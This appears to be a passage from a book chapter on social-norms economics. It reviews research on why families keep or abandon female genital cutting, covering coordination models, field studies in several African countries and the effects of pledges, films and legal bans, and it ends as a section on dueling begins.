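A marriage pool is a group of families whose children marry one another. In the marriage-matching game, any mix of cutting and non-cutting families within a pool is unstable, so we would expect either nearly all of them to cut or nearly none. Mackie (2000), in *Female Genital Cutting*, concluded that cutting may persist in a pool for generations, but if it ends, it will end quickly and almost completely. He compared cutting to the painful dental work that American parents put their children through for good teeth. If these parents learned that the work was dangerous, they would still hesitate to stop while other parents' children had good teeth.

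The account also implies that some parents will cut their daughters against their own convictions, and later surveys gave this some support. Congdon Fors, Isaksson and Lindskog (2021), in *Harmful Norms*, cite a Nigerian study by Akinsanya and Gbadebo in which many people who said they disapproved of cutting practiced it anyway. Hayford found in a 1998 Kenyan national survey that mothers in the same community tended to make the same choice, even after she controlled for their individual characteristics.

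Neither finding is strong evidence. Neighbors often share a religion and beliefs about women's bodies, so their choices would be correlated even if no family cared what the others did. People who tell an interviewer they disapprove may be giving the answer they think the interviewer wants.

### Cutting rates in Sudan

Efferson and colleagues wanted a measure of cutting that didn't depend on what parents said. They worked in Gezira, a Sudanese state where families usually have their daughters cut by the summer before they start primary school at age six. Families almost always put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut, and at no other time in her early childhood. Traces of the henna stay on her toenails for several weeks.

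In June and July 2013, nine teams of doctors and photographers visited 45 schools, each in a different community. The photographers took pictures of the feet of nearly all the girls starting school. During the medical examination that the state already funded for new pupils, the doctors also asked whether each girl had been "purified", the local word for cutting, and if so when. The researchers used the photographs and the answers to classify about 2,300 girls, roughly fifty per community.

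One community had a cutting rate of 100%. The other 44 had rates between 0% and 100%, and when the researchers ranked them from lowest to highest, the rates rose smoothly. If some communities had settled on cutting and others on not cutting, the rates should have had a gap in the middle.

They then compared three statistical models using the AICc, a score that falls as a model's fit to the data improves and rises with each quantity the model has to estimate. A lower score is better.

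| Model | Assumption | Estimated quantities | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | All communities have the same underlying rate | 1 | 433.6 |
| Coordination | There are two kinds of community, one with a high rate and one with a low rate | 3 | 320.1 |
| Heterogeneous | Communities differ continuously and don't fall into groups | 44 | 269.8 |

The heterogeneous model scored better despite its large penalty. On the usual conversion, a lead of 50 points means the data favor it over the coordination model by about 86 billion to one. That figure slightly overstates the case, because the coordination model allows only two rates. It might also have fitted badly if half the communities had been scattered between 0 and 15% and half between 85 and 100%, even though Mackie would then have been largely right. The smooth climb from low to high is stronger evidence, because it also rules out loose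 clusters.

A marriage pool can be larger or smaller than a community. If a pool covers several villages, they should still all move toward the same practice. But a village could contain two pools, one that cuts and one that doesn't, and its overall rate would fall in the middle. To check, the researchers asked 2,458 adults, each from a different household, whether their family would refuse a marriage within the community because of the other family's cutting practices. In every community, some said yes and some said no. The researchers then built a larger model in which families could choose whether to insist on marrying into families with the same practice, and could sort themselves into separate pools. The model still had no stable mix of cutting and non-cutting families within a community.

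They also gave 2,260 adults an implicit association test, which uses rapid judgments to measure how strongly people connect one thing with another. Participants saw drawings of girls, whose clothing marked them as cut or uncut, and heard recordings of positive and negative words. Scores ran from −2, for someone who associated cut girls with good things and uncut girls with bad ones, to 2 for the reverse. The scores had a single peak and averaged 0.06, whereas two opposed norms in Gezira should have produced one cluster below zero and another above. The test did seem to measure something real, because people in communities with more cutting had more favorable associations with cut girls.

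These results refute the idea that a shared tipping point keeps Gezira's families cutting. Families who cut live next door to families who don't, and neither practice seems to be displacing the other. A community moving between equilibria would also have an intermediate cutting rate for a time, but in the simple model the change is fast, so researchers would be unlikely to find 44 of 45 communities in the middle of it.

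The results leave open whether some families care about matching. Every community had people who said they would refuse a marriage over cutting, and the researchers stressed that they had not shown marriage to be irrelevant, only that other motives could outweigh it. A family that thinks its religion demands cutting, or that cutting makes a girl properly feminine, might continue even if most of its neighbors stopped.

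### Pressure from other women

Two years before the Sudanese fieldwork, *Dynamics of change in the practice of female genital cutting in Senegambia* (Shell-Duncan, Wander and colleagues, 2011) questioned whether marriage was the main pressure behind the practice. The researchers held about 300 interviews and 28 group discussions in Senegal and The Gambia, and surveyed 1,220 mothers aged 18 to 40.

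Most of the mothers (72%) disagreed that an uncut girl would have difficulty finding a husband, as did 68% of the women who were cut themselves. None of the people interviewed said that cutting brought a richer or better husband. In about one marriage in eight, a cut woman married into a non-cutting family or an uncut woman married into a cutting one.

Mixed marriages were still far rarer than random pairing would produce. Cutting status matched in 88% of marriages, compared with an expected 51%. Ethnicity accounts for much of this, since most people married within their own group, but matching also seemed to occur within groups that contained both kinds of family. Shell-Duncan and colleagues count this partly against Mackie's theory, which they read as implying that non-cutting families should not object to a cut bride. The marriage-matching game assumes that they do object, so the pattern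 fits it quite well.

The interviews explain the pattern better than the marriage figures do. Interviewees said that when an uncut woman married into a cutting family, the trouble came from the other women in the household. They would call her *solima*, which means an uncut woman but also rude, ignorant and dirty. Cut women of all ages harassed uncut women and shut them out of weddings and other ceremonies. Some women chose to be cut long after their wedding, when they no longer needed to find a husband.

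Shell-Duncan and colleagues concluded that cutting was a peer convention. In a poor region where people depend on friends and relatives for work, childcare and help in a crisis, a young wife who moves to her husband's village has to build a new support network. Being cut allows her to join one. In return, she defers to the older women, and when she is old, younger women will defer to her.

This account explains why nearly all Mandinka families have traditionally cut their daughters and nearly all Wolof families have not, although the two peoples have long lived together and intermarried. The marriage convention can't easily explain this difference. If cutting were a condition of marriage, it should have spread from one people to the other, whereas a norm among friends need not spread this way because circles of friends can stay more separate.

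In the marriage game, every family would be better off if cutting ended. But if cutting gives older women authority, ending it would make them worse off, so the norm is harmful but not simply inefficient. Enforcing the norm may even benefit the enforcer. In the models of moralistic punishment, people who punish make themselves worse off for the good of the group. A woman who excludes her uncut neighbors protects the value of her own membership, so she does it without pressure from others.

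In the peer account, Shell-Duncan and colleagues suggest that cutting signals to other women that a girl has learned to respect her elders, traditionally through weeks of training in the bush. But Gambian families had largely dropped this training, which weakens the account, because cutting can't show that a girl was well trained if she had no training. Compared with their mothers, daughters were cut younger, and more often at home and without a ceremony, though the form of cutting had not changed. Cutting may now simply be a badge of membership, which is closer to an ordinary convention, in which any shared mark would do.

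Marriage may matter more elsewhere. Using surveys from 13 African countries, Wagner found that cut women were more likely to be married than uncut women of the same age, village and ethnic group (cited in Congdon Fors et al.).

### A reply from Senegambia

Wander and Shell-Duncan (2020), in *Social norm coordination and readiness to change female genital cutting*, used the same survey to look for the pattern missing in Gezira. They defined a community as women who shared a village and an ethnic group, reasoning that people deal mostly with their own group even in a mixed village. Cutting rates in these communities clustered near zero and 100%, as Mackie would predict, but about a third fell in between.

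The researchers scored 820 women on how far they agreed with statements about the benefits of cutting, such as that it teaches girls to respect their elders. The scores also divided, with one peak mostly of cut women and a separate peak mostly of uncut women. Wander and Shell-Duncan argued that Efferson and colleagues had dismissed the coordination account too early. An implicit association test measures snap reactions, which may be a poor guide to a decision that parents think over. Of the 820 women, 690 called cutting a very important tradition and 680 agreed that it was very painful, so most must have held both views.

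In Burkina Faso and its neighbors, *Political Efforts to Eliminate Female Genital Cutting* (Kudo 2019) also found a fairly sharp break in cutting rates between communities, so the smooth spread of rates in Gezira may be less typical than it seemed.

However, clustering is weaker evidence for coordination than its absence is against it. Ethnicity predicts cutting very strongly in Senegambia, so dividing villages by ethnic group will produce rates near zero and 100% whatever the reason Mandinka families cut and Wolof families don't. They might be following their neighbors, or each family might be doing what it believes is right. The larger model from the Sudan study doesn't resolve this question either. It lets families choose their pool, and they would presumably prefer one where they could marry off their children without cutting their daughters. People can't choose their ethnic group like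 this, so two norms could survive side by side.

One of Wander and Shell-Duncan's own results is awkward for the coordination account. They sorted the 820 women by what they wanted and what they expected to happen:

| Group | Share of women |
|---|---|
| Support cutting, and their girls will or may be cut | 44% |
| Oppose cutting, but their girls will be cut | under 1% |
| Undecided, and their girls will or may be cut | 22% |
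| Oppose cutting, and their girls will not or may not be cut | 24% |
| Support cutting or are undecided, but their girls will not be cut | 10% |

The second group is almost empty, but it should be large if the custom survived because families were afraid to stop alone. Far more women were going along with a decision not to cut than were cutting against their will. Some of the fifth group may have been responding to Senegal's ban or to local campaigns, and some women may have persuaded themselves to approve of what they expected to do anyway. Still, most of the women in this sample who expected to cut seem to have wanted to, or at least to have had no settled objection.

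### Families with different thresholds

The marriage-matching game assumes that all families are alike. *Persistent norms and tipping points* (Novak, 2020) drops that assumption. Novak explained in an interview with Koldas (2020), *Beyond the Tipping Point*, that one household might be ready to stop cutting when half the community has stopped, while another waits until 70% have. A community can then settle at a point where some families continue the practice and others do not.

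A small change to the marriage game shows how this works. Suppose that each family places a private value *v* on cutting, whatever its neighbors do. For a family that thinks cutting is a religious duty, *v* is positive. For a family that finds it abhorrent, *v* is negative. Cutting is now worth *pb* − *c* + *v*, where *p* is again the share of families that cut, *b* the benefit of a marriage and *c* the cost of cutting. Not cutting is still worth (1 − *p*)*b*. A family therefore cuts when *p* is at least

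(*b* + *c* − *v*)/(2*b*).

With *b* = 10 and *c* = 2, as before, this comes to (12 − *v*)/20. A family with no private feelings either way has the old threshold of 60%. Now take a community of 100 families with four different views:

| Number of families | Private value *v* | When they cut |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | Always |
| 20 | 4 | If at least 40% of families cut |
| 30 | −2 | If at least 70% of families cut |
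| 20 | −10 | Never |

Suppose the 80 families in the first three groups cut and those in the last group do not. At 80%, every family prefers what it is already doing, so the community can stay like this indefinitely, with cutting and non-cutting families living side by side.

If 11 of the 30 families in the third group stop together, the share falls to 69%. This is below the threshold for the other 19, so they stop as well. The share then stays at 50%, because the 20 families in the second group still prefer to cut. If 11 of those can be persuaded to stop, the share falls to 39%, the other nine follow, and the rate settles at 30%. To an observer, cutting would seem to collapse and then get stuck. The last 30 families would cut even if no one else did, so no agreement to stop together will bring the rate to zero.

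A community may also have no tipping point at all. Suppose 30 of 100 families always cut, 30 never do, and the thresholds of the other 40 are spread evenly from zero to 100%. The only stable rate is then 50%. If a campaign temporarily brings the rate down to 40%, 46 families still want to cut (30 plus 40% of the other 40), so the rate starts to climb back.

This could explain the Sudanese results. If the mix of private views differs slightly between communities, each will settle at its own rate of cutting, and the rates will spread smoothly across the range. Families could still be influencing one another.

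Novak tested her account with data on five generations of women in Burkina Faso, where about three-quarters of adult women have undergone cutting. According to Congdon Fors and colleagues, she found that some communities seem to have had a tipping point after which cutting fell to zero, while others have stayed at a stable intermediate rate. Novak told Koldas that she hoped her paper would be "a nail in the coffin" for the coordination account. The paper is strong evidence against a single tipping point shared by everyone. But if a household will stop only when half its neighbors have stopped, its decision still depends on theirs, so Novak's account keeps much of Mackie's.

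### Separating social pressure from private belief

When families can differ in their preferences, cutting rates alone can't show whether social pressure sustains the practice. Congdon Fors and colleagues show in a simple model that private preferences can produce cutting rates of zero or 100% without social pressure, and that a stable mix of families who cut and families who don't can arise even under strong social pressure. They therefore examined how neighbors affected mothers whose own views were known. They used 34 national surveys conducted in 11 African countries between 1992 and 2018, which recorded whether each mother supported cutting and whether her daughter had been cut. For each daughter, they calculated the cutting rate among girls of the same ethnic group and region born one to six years earlier.

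This rate strongly predicted whether a girl would be cut, even among mothers who gave the same answer about whether they supported cutting. Some mothers may have misreported their views, so the researchers added two tests that they expected to be less affected by misreporting. One compared the spread of opinion across communities with the spread of behavior. If mothers follow the majority in their community, the cutting rate will be above 70% where 70% of mothers favor cutting, and below 30% where only 30% do. Behavior should therefore be more extreme than opinion, and it was, in the combined data and in most of the countries.

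The other test compared mothers who favor cutting with mothers who oppose it. A mother who favors it needs little encouragement, so her likelihood of having her daughter cut should rise quickly once some of her neighbors do the same, then level off. For a mother who opposes it, most of the rise should come when nearly everyone around her has their daughters cut. This pattern also appeared in most countries.

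Among mothers who had moved between regions, the cutting rates where they grew up and where they now lived both predicted whether their daughters would be cut. These mothers seem to have kept some of their earlier beliefs and also adapted to their new neighbors.

Congdon Fors and colleagues concluded that cutting is often socially interdependent, though the strict all-or-nothing version fits only a few countries. Their evidence is the best available on this point because it covers so many places, but it has a gap because mothers don't always make the decision. If a grandmother or father can overrule a mother who opposes cutting, her daughter is more likely to be cut where cutting is popular, because the relatives who overrule her are more likely to favor it. Behavior would then be more extreme than mothers' opinions even if families didn't care what their neighbors did.

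Bellemare, Novak and Steinmetz (2015), in *All in the family*, emphasize the household much more. They analyzed surveys of 310,613 women in 13 West African countries and found that, on average, individual and household factors accounted for 87% of the variation in support for cutting. The village and everything beyond it accounted for the rest. Even within the same household, women who were cut were 16 percentage points more likely to support the practice than women who were not.

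But these figures measure opinions, while a convention governs what people do. In a village where every family cuts because the others do, women could still disagree sharply about whether cutting is good, and nearly all the variation in their opinions would lie within the village. The finding does undermine the idea that the members of a village share one attitude to cutting. It also suggests that the practice could persist without any pressure from neighbors if women who have undergone cutting come to approve of it and then choose it for their daughters.

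Trends over time don't clearly favor either side. *The socioeconomic dynamics of trends in female genital mutilation/cutting across Africa* (2020) found faster proportional declines in countries where cutting was initially less common, and presented this as support for the convention account, since a minority practice gets less reinforcement. However, countries are much larger than marriage pools, and those with low rates may have had more education or earlier campaigns.

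The most detailed recent study, *Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia* (Myers, Gurmu and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 5,163 adults in a rural Arsi Oromo area where cutting was already in steep decline. Families there traditionally had a daughter cut about a month before her wedding. In 2010, mothers in the area reported that 87% of their married daughters aged 35 or over were cut, compared with 53% of those under 25. By 2021–22, only 6.3% of adults said they wanted cutting for a daughter or daughter-in-law, and 90% thought their neighbors would disapprove of a family that arranged it.

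Myers and colleagues found almost no sign of a coordination norm. Few people wanted cutting, and most of those who did thought that some of their neighbors wanted it too, but they usually estimated the share at around 10%. Only about one in twenty estimated it at half or more, so hardly any of them can have been conforming to what they thought was the majority view. However, a community that had recently passed a tipping point would look much the same, with most people against cutting and a few still supporting it for private reasons, so the survey is better evidence about why the last supporters remain than about why nearly every family once took part.

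The 6.3% may also be too low, because cutting is illegal in Ethiopia and some people may have hidden their support for it. In 2016, researchers used indirect questions, which let people answer without revealing their own position, and estimated that 22% of the same population favored cutting, though support may have fallen since then.

Myers and colleagues also asked roughly half the participants to name people they chatted with, people they respected and people they could borrow money from. Supporters of cutting tended to be connected to other supporters in all three networks, but the researchers found no clear clustering in the network of people who gave advice on preparing a daughter for marriage. This fits the Senegambian evidence that everyday relationships matter more than the search for a husband. A single survey can't show whether people had persuaded their friends or had chosen friends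 who already agreed with them. Myers and colleagues thought persuasion was more likely, since few people would choose someone to chat with or borrow from because of their views on cutting.

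## Attempts to end female genital cutting

Surveys don't show clearly whether families who cut their daughters are following their neighbors or simply share their beliefs. Campaigns against cutting provide a different kind of evidence because each one changes something specific, such as what parents know about the health risks or what they expect other families to do. If cutting then declines, whatever the campaign changed was probably helping to sustain the practice.

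*Changing Culture and Norms in Developing Countries* (La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) describes a person's choice as depending on how much they value an action in itself, what they materially gain or lose by it, and how many other people do it. Films and health classes are mostly meant to change the value parents place on cutting, bans add a material penalty, and public pledges are meant to change what families expect of one another.

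### Pledges in Senegal

Tostan, a nongovernmental organization in Senegal, runs village classes on health, human rights and literacy. In July 1997, women who had taken the classes in the village of Malicounda Bambara publicly declared that their community would stop cutting girls. But their children married people from other villages, which had made no such commitment. Demba Diawara, an imam from a nearby village, saw that all the villages that intermarried would have to decide together, and he walked from one to the next to talk to his relatives. In February 1998, thirteen villages jointly declared that they would stop cutting girls.

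Mackie had recommended a very similar pledge in 1996, though the villagers seem to have worked theirs out for themselves. Each family could see how many others were joining, and the pledge covered the people whose children might marry theirs. If Mackie was right, once enough families joined, they would lose nothing by stopping. Thousands of communities have since made similar declarations.

*The TOSTAN Program* (Diop et al., 2004) compared 20 villages that took the classes with 20 that didn't, in a part of southern Senegal where most women had undergone cutting. Approval of cutting fell sharply among the women who took part, and they later reported that fewer of their daughters had been cut. A 2008 UNICEF evaluation found that cutting was much rarer among young girls in villages that had made declarations years earlier than in comparison villages, but it had not disappeared.

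These studies can't isolate the effect of the pledge, because villages first went through a long course of classes, which may have caused most of the decline. Senegal also banned cutting in 1999, so a mother who had her daughter cut after publicly promising to stop had both the promise and the law as reasons to lie about it. *Effectiveness of Interventions Designed to Prevent Female Genital Mutilation/Cutting* (Berg and Denison, 2012) reviewed eight controlled studies of various programs and rated them all methodologically weak. Novak's view that families have different thresholds also fits the incomplete decline better than the simplest convention account does.

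UN agencies still favor having communities deliberate and then publicly commit to stopping. allAfrica's *Gambia* (2026) reports that, according to the agencies' joint program, reductions are sharpest where communities do this. But communities that make such a commitment have probably already begun to change their minds.

A trial in Somalia came closer to testing the declaration by itself. Somalis call infibulation "Pharaonic" cutting and the less invasive forms "Sunna". In *Changing Harmful Norms*, La Ferrara (2025) describes meetings that she and her colleagues organized with more than 8,000 men and women in 141 communities. At every meeting, people voted anonymously on whether to abolish Pharaonic cutting, then guessed how many others had voted to abolish it, with a reward for accuracy. In randomly chosen communities, the organizers then announced the result, asked people to declare their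 position publicly, or did both. In the rest, the meeting ended after the guesses.

| What followed the vote | Daughters uncut, with no plan to cut them |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.6% |
| Announcement of the result | 6.8% |
| Public declarations | 4.3% |
| Both | 5.2% |

The announcement on its own had a clear effect. The evidence was weaker for the announcement and declarations combined, and declarations on their own had no detectable effect. The people who responded were mainly those who had underestimated how many others wanted to abolish Pharaonic cutting, which suggests that mistaken beliefs about others' opinions had kept some families from abandoning it.

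Public declarations seemed to help only where people already expected wide support for abolition. There, 2.1% of daughters had Pharaonic cutting after meetings with declarations, compared with 4.9% after meetings that ended with the vote. Where people expected less support, the figures were 5.4% with declarations and 3.8% without, so declarations may have done harm. In about a fifth of communities, fewer people declared their support for abolition in public than had voted for it in secret, which would have made abolition look less popular than it was.

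The trial doesn't refute Tostan's approach, because people attended one meeting rather than a long course of classes, and nobody at these meetings promised anything about whom their sons would marry. But it suggests that a pledge can fail if organizers ask for it before people know how many others agree with them, and that a secret ballot is an inexpensive way to find out.

### Films in Sudan

Families in Gezira already disagreed about cutting, and Vogt and colleagues (2016) built on that disagreement in *Changing cultural attitudes towards female genital cutting*. Many other campaigns treat the practice as one that everyone in a community supports, so the case against it has to come from outside. The researchers produced four feature-length films about the daily life of the same extended family. In three of them, the relatives also argue about whether to keep cutting their girls. One of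 these films deals with values such as health and religion, another with marriage prospects, and the third with both. The fourth film, the control, leaves out cutting.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to a film and then gave them an implicit association test like the one in the earlier Sudanese study. All three films about cutting improved attitudes toward uncut girls compared with the control. In the second experiment, they showed the films in 122 communities and tested people some days later. The film that covered both values and marriage had the most lasting effect. This might be because parents worry about both and addressing only one leaves the other worry in place, or just because the combined film gave people more to think about.

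These results show that attitudes can shift without anyone promising to stop cutting or an outsider telling people their culture is wrong. But the researchers measured only attitudes, and a mother who comes to feel more warmly about uncut girls might still have her own daughter cut if her mother-in-law insists.

### Whom to persuade first

The viewers who most favored cutting were the least likely to change their minds. In *The promise and the peril of using social influence*, Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020) asked what this means for spillovers, the further change that occurs when families persuaded by a campaign influence the rest. Most campaigns are run in the hope of producing spillovers.

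If all families have the same tipping point, a campaign only has to persuade enough of them, but if their tipping points differ, it also matters a great deal which ones it persuades. Let *q* be the share of families who have stopped cutting and *F*(*q*) the share who are willing to stop once *q* have done so. If every family reconsiders once a year, next year's share is *F*(*q*). A campaign changes *F* by persuading some families to stop regardless of what others do.

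In a hypothetical community of 100 families, all practice female genital cutting. Thirty amenable families will stop once 15% of the community has stopped, forty moderate families will stop at 50%, and thirty resistant families will stop at 90%. A campaign has the resources to approach thirty families.

If the program persuades the thirty amenable families, 30% of families have stopped cutting. The moderate families are waiting for 50%, so no other families stop. If it persuades the thirty resistant families instead, the amenable families follow, bringing the share that has stopped to 60%. The moderate families then follow too, and cutting ends. A random thirty would include nine amenable, twelve moderate and nine resistant families. The remaining amenable families would join them, then the remaining moderate ones, and the share would settle at 79%.

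Resistant families are hard to persuade. Suppose all the amenable families a campaign approaches agree to stop cutting, but only two-thirds of the moderate ones and one-third of the resistant ones do.

| Families approached | Final share who stop if all agree | Final share if resistant families are harder to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| 30 most amenable | 30% | 30% |
| 30 at random | 79% | 41% |
| 30 most resistant | 100% | 10% |

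Approaching the resistant families is now the worst choice, because the ten who agree are too few to persuade anyone else. A random sample does best, and Efferson and colleagues likewise conclude that a representative sample is the more robust target. Organizers who rely on volunteers are likely to get the most amenable families, whom neighbors could most easily have won over later.

In their simulations, however, the choice of target usually mattered much less than people's prior views. The decision to stop cutting spread widely when most families were already amenable, whoever the campaign reached, and hardly at all when most were resistant. The size and target of the campaign greatly affected spillovers only when the thresholds were fairly evenly balanced between these extremes.

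Spillovers face another obstacle if cutting is part of a group's identity. Efferson and colleagues argue that spillovers may then depend on breaking the link between cutting and identity. A Mandinka mother in Senegambia may know many uncut Wolof women, but she has no reason to see them as a sign that people like her are stopping. If she also thinks a Mandinka family that stops cutting has abandoned its people, that family's example won't influence her either.

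### A milder form as a stepping stone

Somali parents have largely replaced Pharaonic cutting (infibulation) with the milder Sunna form. Almost all women cut in the 1970s and 1980s had the Pharaonic form, but Sunna began to spread in the early 1990s and became more common among girls cut from the mid-2000s on. During those years, human rights campaigns stressed the dangers of infibulation, and religious leaders rejected it as un-Islamic but approved of Sunna. Parents who have switched to Sunna may find it easier to stop cutting completely, or they may see no reason to change further.

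*A Stepping-Stone Approach to Norm Transitions* (Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues, 2025) models the choice with three actions: L for Pharaonic cutting, M for Sunna and H for no cutting. The letters stand for low, medium and high intrinsic benefit, which is what the action is worth to a family apart from other people's reactions. These benefits are *u*(L), *u*(M) and *u*(H). Families disapprove of those who choose differently, and they disapprove more strongly when the difference is greater. The social penalty between families who choose L and M is *s*(L,M), and likewise for the other pairs. A family's payoff is its intrinsic benefit minus the average penalty from everyone else.

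Sunna is a stepping stone from Pharaonic cutting to no cutting if all of these hold:

*s*(L,M) ≤ *u*(M) − *u*(L)

*s*(M,H) ≤ *u*(H) − *u*(M)

*s*(L,H) − *s*(L,M) > *u*(H) − *u*(M)

The top line means that where everyone practices Pharaonic cutting, a family can switch to Sunna without being worse off. The middle line means that where everyone practices Sunna, a family can stop cutting without being worse off. The bottom line means that where everyone practices Pharaonic cutting, a family does better by switching to Sunna than by stopping outright. Together, the three lines imply that the penalty for one large step is greater than the combined penalties for two small ones, or *s*(L,H) > *s*(L,M) + *s*(M,H).

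*A Stepping Stone Approach to Understanding Harmful Norms* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example. Its numbers are multiplied by ten here. The intrinsic benefits are 0 for Pharaonic cutting, 5 for Sunna and 10 for no cutting. The penalty is 4 between neighboring practices and 15 between Pharaonic cutting and no cutting. The last column shows what happens if the penalty between Sunna and no cutting is 7.5 instead of 4.

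| A family's choice | Payoff if all others choose Pharaonic | Payoff if all others choose Sunna | Same, with the higher penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharaonic | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Sunna | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| No cutting | −5 | 6 | 2.5 |

Without Sunna, no family would give up Pharaonic cutting, because its payoff would fall from 0 to −5 if it stopped alone. Once Sunna is available, families switch to it. With the lower penalty, they then gain by stopping completely, so cutting disappears, but with the higher penalty Sunna becomes the new norm.

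The two cases look the same for a long time. Even with the lower penalty, no family gains by choosing no cutting until about 86% have switched to Sunna, because the remaining Pharaonic families penalize not cutting so heavily. An observer who saw half the population switch to Sunna couldn't tell from that alone whether the practice would last.

Making the milder form safer can also discourage families from giving up cutting altogether. If Sunna were worth 7.5 instead of 5, a family that stopped cutting while everyone else practiced Sunna would be worse off, getting only 6 even with the lower penalty. This may apply in Somalia, where Gulesci and colleagues asked people about the consequences of each form practiced in their community. 75% named at least one health complication of Pharaonic cutting, but only 6% named one for Sunna. Parents who believe Sunna is harmless have little to gain by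 giving it up. But 64% of the surveyed women with Pharaonic cutting said they had suffered complications, compared with 12% of those with Sunna, so even a permanent switch to Sunna would spare many girls serious harm.

The researchers also asked how parents would feel if their son wanted to marry a girl whose cutting status differed from their own daughter's. About 69% of respondents thought parents who had chosen Pharaonic cutting would be unhappy with an uncut bride, and 53% thought they would be unhappy with a Sunna bride. For parents who had chosen Sunna, 55% expected unhappiness with an uncut bride. If penalties are proportional to these percentages, the penalty for moving directly from Pharaonic cutting to no cutting is 69, while moving through Sunna brings a total of 108 (53 + 55), so Sunna isn't a useful intermediate step. But the percentages only measure how many people expect disapproval,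 and the penalty also depends on how much that disapproval would hurt.

A better test uses the choices parents made from 1971 to 2019. If Pharaonic families penalized no cutting much more heavily than Sunna, parents should have become more willing to choose no cutting over Sunna as Pharaonic cutting grew rarer. After accounting for the share of uncut women, Gulesci and colleagues found that parents became less willing. When they used their estimated model to simulate future choices, the population settled on Sunna. The result held when they assumed that parents responded only to choices from the last ten or twenty years. The 2021 version of the paper drew a more hopeful conclusion about communities where people expected little disapproval of not cutting.

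La Ferrara also reports a simulation in which a campaign moves 10% of people from Sunna to no cutting, and the rest of the population then follows. This result is encouraging, but the 10% figure is uncertain. In the yearly data for the whole sample, each additional percentage point of uncut women roughly triples the odds that parents choose no cutting over Sunna, but in the data split by district, it raises those odds by only about 40%. Almost every woman was cut for most of the period, so the data provide very little evidence of how parents behave when 10% of women are uncut.

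### Bans and backlash

Sunna, the milder form, may itself have originated in a ban. According to historical accounts cited by Gulesci and colleagues, it first appeared in Sudan after the British colonial authorities prohibited infibulation in 1945. But in colonial Kenya, when Protestant missions began requiring Kikuyu church members to renounce cutting in 1929, many left and founded their own churches and schools. The Kikuyu Central Association, which was already campaigning against the colonial seizure of land, defended the custom.

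Missionaries had also introduced the pledge against footbinding, but Chinese parents took it voluntarily, and it helped their daughters find husbands. The Kenyan missions made signing a renunciation of cutting a condition of church membership during a dispute over land, and refusing to sign became a way for Kikuyu to show whose side they were on.

In 1956, during the Mau Mau uprising against British rule, a council of elders in the Meru district banned cutting with colonial officials' support. Lynn Thomas, in *Ngaitana (I Will Circumcise Myself)* (1996), found that the authorities charged more than 2,400 people with defying the ban over the next three years. Girls in Meru began to cut each other. The marriage-matching game doesn't explain this well, because their parents weren't arranging the cutting to find them husbands. Shell-Duncan and colleagues' peer account explains it better, since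 cutting was how the girls came to be recognized as women.

The Gambia banned cutting in 2015 but convicted no one until August 2023, when a court found three women guilty of cutting eight infant girls. The Standard's *The Gambia at risk of rolling back anti-FGM laws* reports that religious leaders then paid the women's fines and campaigned against the ban as a foreign imposition, while the country's Supreme Islamic Council ruled that Islam requires cutting. In 2024 a member of the National Assembly introduced a bill to repeal the ban. Opponents brought survivors to testify and obtained a ruling from Al-Azhar University in Cairo that Islam does not require the practice. The bill failed that July.

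The same lawmaker and several religious leaders then took the case to the Supreme Court, where they argue that the ban violates their constitutional rights to religious and cultural freedom. In its account of the hearings, allAfrica's *West Africa* quotes a prominent Muslim leader who, when asked about two babies who had died after being cut, replied that "if someone dies, it's God's will" and said that the practice usefully reduces women's sexual desire. The Point's *Gender Analysis* (2026) reports that the court heard government and medical experts on July 9, 2026. The court had not ruled as of early August.

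The Gambian ban faced no serious opposition for eight years because hardly anyone enforced it, and the first convictions set off the backlash. The Standard's *Women's Activism In The Context Of Religious Counter-mobilisation* points out that chiefs preside over the local courts that settle most rural disputes, so a law they ignore has little effect in the villages. An imam who pays a convicted woman's fine removes most of the penalty and shows everyone that a respected man approves of what she did.

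La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott discuss a model by Bénabou and Tirole that helps explain why the timing of a ban matters. In the model, people care what their choices reveal about them, and material incentives work better when most people already behave as desired, because the few who don't attract stigma. Associated Press' *Meet Gambia's fathers fighting against female genital cutting* puts the rate of cutting in The Gambia's Upper River Region at 97%. A conviction there carries little stigma, because nearly every family has done the same.

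Enforcement is also too rare to frighten many people. allAfrica counts 711 court cases over cutting in 2025 and about four million girls cut each year, or roughly one case for every 5,600 girls. Even so, some bans seem to have worked. *The Impact of Legislation on the Hazard of Female Genital Mutilation/Cutting* (Crisman et al., 2016) found that girls in Burkina Faso were less likely to be cut after the country banned the practice in 1996. Cutting can also decline greatly without a ban, as it did among teenage girls in Sierra Leone, which had not made it a crime. A West African court ruled in 2025 that Sierra Leone's failure to criminalize cutting breached the country's international obligations.

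### What keeps families cutting

Adama Baldeh, a father in the Upper River Region, told the Associated Press that he had refused to believe campaigners who warned him about cutting. His daughter Bintou was cut at three weeks old. When she began to menstruate, her pain was so severe that he had to take her to the emergency ward every month, and a doctor told him that the cutting had caused it. His wife had suffered similar pain and thought it was normal. Baldeh has since refused to let his granddaughter be cut and has joined one of more than thirty fathers' clubs that campaign against the practice.

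This is close to a belief trap. Where 97% of women are cut, a woman in pain has almost no uncut women to compare herself with, so she can't easily discover that cutting is the cause. Once Baldeh understood this, he didn't wait for his neighbors to stop. A campaign group helped make him a campaigner, so he can't be typical, but his case shows that information alone is enough for some families.

A pledge to abandon cutting isn't enough if the parents who sign it lack the authority to keep it. The founder of the fathers' clubs started them after women told him that they wanted to abandon cutting but couldn't make that decision in their own families.

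People in Somalia can sincerely support one form of cutting while only outwardly supporting another. La Ferrara and her colleagues had to limit their ballot to Pharaonic cutting because they found in a pilot that most people sincerely supported Sunna cutting. Announcing the support for Sunna cutting would have corrected few misconceptions and might have strengthened the norm by showing doubters how few they were.

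## Dueling

Parents imposed foot-binding and genital cutting on their daughters, but a duelist risked his own life, often over a single remark, and he might do so even if he thought dueling was wrong. Several economists have argued that the custom was nonetheless useful. It could have persisted because it benefited the gentlemen who dueled, or only because a man who refused when others did not would be penalized.

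### From insult to gunfire

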